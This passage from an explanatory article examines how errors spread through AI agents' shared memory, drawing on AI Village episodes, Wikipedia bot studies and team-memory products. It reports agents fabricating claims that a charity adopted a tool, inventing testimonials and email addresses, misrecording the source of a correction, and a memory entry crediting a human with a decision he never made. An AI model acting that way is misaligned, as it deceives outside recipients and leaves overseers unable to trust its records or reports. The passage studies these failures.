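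Opus 4.1 understood its rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had read and reviewed the tool. It told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The claim then grew over dozens of emails to other organisations:

| Agent | What its emails claimed about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool valuable, and had tested how fast it loaded (o3 had done that test) |
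| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were about to |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had validated the tool and was deploying it globally |

Kozobarich quotes an even larger claim, that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut their screening time by 90 percent.

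Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling case, because its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's false claim of social proof, and the program put that file in every prompt. The agents on the legal tasks also missed most of the contradictions between figures they had read, but those figures were in large folders of documents, while Opus 4.1 had both statements in one short file about one charity.

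The false inference reached the project's public record. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) mentions one polite decline from Heifer, "who had at least reviewed the screener." The blog disputes this because, in the reply it describes, Heifer said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection process was complex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's summary and may have either copied the claim from the transcript or drawn the same wrong conclusion again.

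The agents' next campaign suggests that one bad entry spreading from agent to agent does not explain all of their false claims. They emailed journalists and podcast hosts about a puzzle game, without a misleading claim from Sonnet 4.5 to build on. Most of the Claude agents were accurate at first but began making things up after about five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from them. These agents exaggerated when they promoted something, whether or not they had a false memory to build on. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails and no false ones.

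Few people saw any of this. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in the two campaigns, but they had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails arrived.

Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The search would miss an agent that believes a false entry in its own file, because that agent does not intend to fabricate anything.

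### Corrections that held, faded or went wrong

Gemini 2.5 Pro often misclicked and recorded the result as a fault in the system. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* how other agents adopted these reports, until some stopped attempting tasks they could have done. When the project's director explained that most of the faults were user errors, Gemini 2.5 wrote in its memory that its whole framework had been mistaken, but by the next chess tournament it was again reporting "game-breaking bugs".

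Gemini 3 Pro did not believe the director and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the faults, which the volunteer could not do. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the faults itself through rigorous testing, and left out the director's message. Its file now had the correct conclusion but the wrong source for it, so the file contained no reason to listen to the director the next time.

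One correction lasted longer. By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 believed that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer, and the organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the agents talked it out of the belief in nine minutes, and that the correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini also ran network diagnostics that disproved the theory, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). Afterwards it went back to attributing its misclicks to bugs. Nobody can tell from one case whether the diagnostics or the unanimous group changed its mind. A unanimous group can also talk an agent out of a true belief, as happened in the Mandela effect experiments.

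Agents can also receive a correction and still record the opposite. In a game with hidden saboteurs, the Village voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An organiser explained the next day that the failure had been real. Kozobarich reports that the agents acknowledged the explanation but let the vote stand, and that one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

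Too much doubt can also lead agents to reject a true fact. Davis had left a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, and Opus replied to it and told the group. Sonnet 4.5 confused itself with Opus, searched its own blog for the comment and didn't find it. It announced that the comment didn't seem to exist, and counted this as the group's fourth false report of the day. Opus checked, misread the website's reply form as proof that it had never answered, and told everyone it had hallucinated. It then answered again, saw that there were now two replies, and still published an essay about its supposed hallucination. It withdrew the claim only after a reader pointed out the mistake. Both agents had followed the sensible rule of checking the source, but they made mistakes while checking.

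*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (floomf2653) uses the Village's time-stamped recordings to reconstruct an ordinary missed update from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and Opus 4.5 carried messages between it and the other users. Opus 4.5 relayed a request that Opus 4.6 send all its money to the lender, and also passed the request on to a user called aydi. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed request. Opus 4.5 reported the refusal to two other users but not to aydi, so its conversation with aydi still contained the request but not the refusal.

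The next morning Opus 4.5 read its conversation with aydi, didn't remember writing the messages, and suspected that someone had impersonated it. By then the agents' notes described the requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign, so a genuine message in favour of repayment looked like a forgery. The group logged it as the 66th instance of a manipulation pattern they were tracking. The pseudonymous outside observer floomf2653 blames the wellbeing agent GLM-5.2 for introducing the idea of a campaign, and thinks it led Opus 4.6 to refuse to repay the loan. The timing fits this explanation, but the recordings can't show what Opus 4.6 would have done without GLM-5.2.

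### Bots that undid each other's edits on Wikipedia

Software agents were changing one another's records long before language models. Wikipedia's bots are programs that volunteers write to do chores such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted how often these bots reversed one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reversed other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reversed other humans about 3 times. The paper describes some of these exchanges as fights that went on for years.

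R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They examined what the bots did in these cases and concluded that the overwhelming majority were routine and often cooperative work. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot updates the pages that redirect to it. If the editors later change the name back, another bot restores the old redirects, and a program that compares versions counts this as one bot undoing another.

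The same problem affects measurements of conflict in an agent's memory store. If the mapping provider cuts its limit from 100 to 60 and later raises it back to 100, an agent that correctly records the second change reverses another agent's correct update. The edit history alone looks the same as if two agents had disagreed about the value and overwritten each other. Recording when each limit applied would distinguish the two cases.

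### What builders report about their own systems

Several companies now offer agents a memory that a whole team shares. They explain how their systems work but report few measurements of whether the stored facts are correct.

GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, stores notes about a codebase together with the lines of code that support them. Before an agent uses a note, it rereads those lines in the current version and stores a corrected note if they contradict the old one. This is a practical form of provenance because the agent can always read the source. GitHub has reported that developers merged more of the agent's changes when it had this memory, but the comparison tests the memory as a whole, not the checking step alone. The check also covers only the codebase. If a mapping service changes its limit and a settings file still has the old one, the check would confirm the outdated note.

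OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes similar upkeep for a product whose code Codex agents wrote. One agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. This catches outdated pages that nobody is using, which Copilot misses because it checks information only when it is used. The account covers one team's practice and doesn't compare it with a project that lacked such an agent.

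Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, published by the database company Chroma, describes in more detail what happens when many agents write at once. In Foundation, the system it covers, a group of agents builds a wiki from a company's data and the records of its coding agents. Each agent takes a batch of material, searches for related pages, reads them and edits those that need it, which can take several minutes.

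An early version merged the edits with Git, the standard tool for combining changes to code. Escriva lists eight edits that agents abandoned. In three cases the agent gave up after repeated merge conflicts, and in four because another agent had changed the page since it last read it. In the eighth, the agent correctly saw that the page already contained the information. The other seven pages missed an update, which left old versions in place. Several agents skipped the page to avoid a conflict. The total number of edits isn't given, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

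In the current version, an agent locks a page when it first reads it, and other agents have to wait. This would have prevented the routing agent's late write of the old limit. If the routing agent's batch had arrived first, it would have locked the page from 11:58 to 12:08, and the reporting agent would have read 100 afterwards and replaced it with 60. When an agent needs a page locked by an agent with a newer batch, the program interrupts the agent with the newer batch, keeps its edits so far, and has it start the batch again. One interrupted agent recognised its earlier work from the source labels on the page and didn't add it twice.

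Chroma reports that 39.7 percent of interrupted agents later went back to the page that had caused the interruption, but gives no sample size. The figure suggests that many of the collisions involved pages the agents needed. It does not measure the wiki's accuracy, and Escriva leaves it to the model to make logically sound edits.

Tencent's Team Memory, released in beta in August 2026, mainly controls who can read what. It stores chat histories, procedures, documents and codebase maps, each with an owner, a version and a status. New items are private until someone shares them. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found nothing in the product's documentation about correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or about settling a disagreement between two agents' memories.

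Developers raised the same questions within hours of the launch. One asked whose memory wins when two teammates' agents record contradictory facts about the same part of a program. These are sensible worries about the design, but none of the developers Kerner quotes reports an actual failure. Tencent says its underlying memory system raised the score from 48 to 76 percent on the company's own test of whether an agent still applies what it has learned about a user. That test covers one user's preferences, not errors that spread through a team.

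A builder who watches closely can catch errors that no product would report. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes a shared store in which agents leave documents for later agents. While reading one agent's reasoning as it worked, Phil Ward saw that it was following a decision attributed to "Phil". Ward had never made that decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had written it into a document. Ward told the agent, which corrected the document. Ward reports that this has happened a few times.

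Ward argues that such entries are harder to correct than ordinary mistakes because models learn to defer to human decisions. Hu and Ramachandran's finding about official-sounding sources is consistent with this. Recording which agent wrote each line would at least have shown that the decision didn't come directly from Ward.

### How often does this happen?

Kerner cites a June 2026 survey by VB Pulse, VentureBeat's own research, in which 57 percent of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context. Kerner does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. The figure counts companies rather than wrong answers, so a company with one such error a year counts the same as one with an error every day. It also combines missing and inconsistent context, and may not cover outdated facts on which all records agree. Companies that investigate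 their errors carefully are more likely to trace one to its cause, so they could look worse than companies that never check.

Observations from the Village don't show how often such events happen either. Tekofsky calls them existence proofs, which show only that something can happen. Each model normally has a single instance with a single memory file, so an observer can't separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of its memory file. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have concluded that its computer was broken, but can't answer because the Gemini in the Village had months of bug reports in its memory.

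The people who write about the Village also choose which episodes to report, and a phantom mailing list is more interesting to read about than a week of accurate notes. Kozobarich wrote or co-wrote two of the accounts of agents suspecting the staff of gaslighting, so those two don't independently confirm each other.

Newer models have behaved better in some respects. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 hasn't shown o3's habit of inventing resources, and the organisers removed o3 after months of false information. But a group of 2026 agents produced the mistaken impersonation report, so better models haven't ended the problem.

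A few comparisons by the project come closer to showing causes. In one goal, the agents competed at playing games, announced in a shared chat which ones they were beating, and copied each other's choices. When Tekofsky's team repeated the goal without the chat, the agents stuck with the game they had started on. The agents that copied scored higher than they would have alone, so the chat that spread o3's mailing list to everyone also spread useful information. The team also gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group.

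Errors that nobody notices are the hardest to count. Ward caught the invented decision only by happening to read the agent's reasoning at the right moment, and can't say how many others got through. For most of the project's life, the Village's agents thought they lacked permission to turn on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites. Any of them could have done it, and a single attempt at any time would have exposed the mistake. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that they corrected it on days 324 and 325 and calls it a year-long misconception, although the Village was then less than eleven months old.

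Binksmith has released transcripts of more than a year of the Village's work to researchers. They could draw entries from the memory files at random and check each one against what had happened. This would also catch errors that nobody reported, at least where the transcripts contain enough evidence to recognise them.
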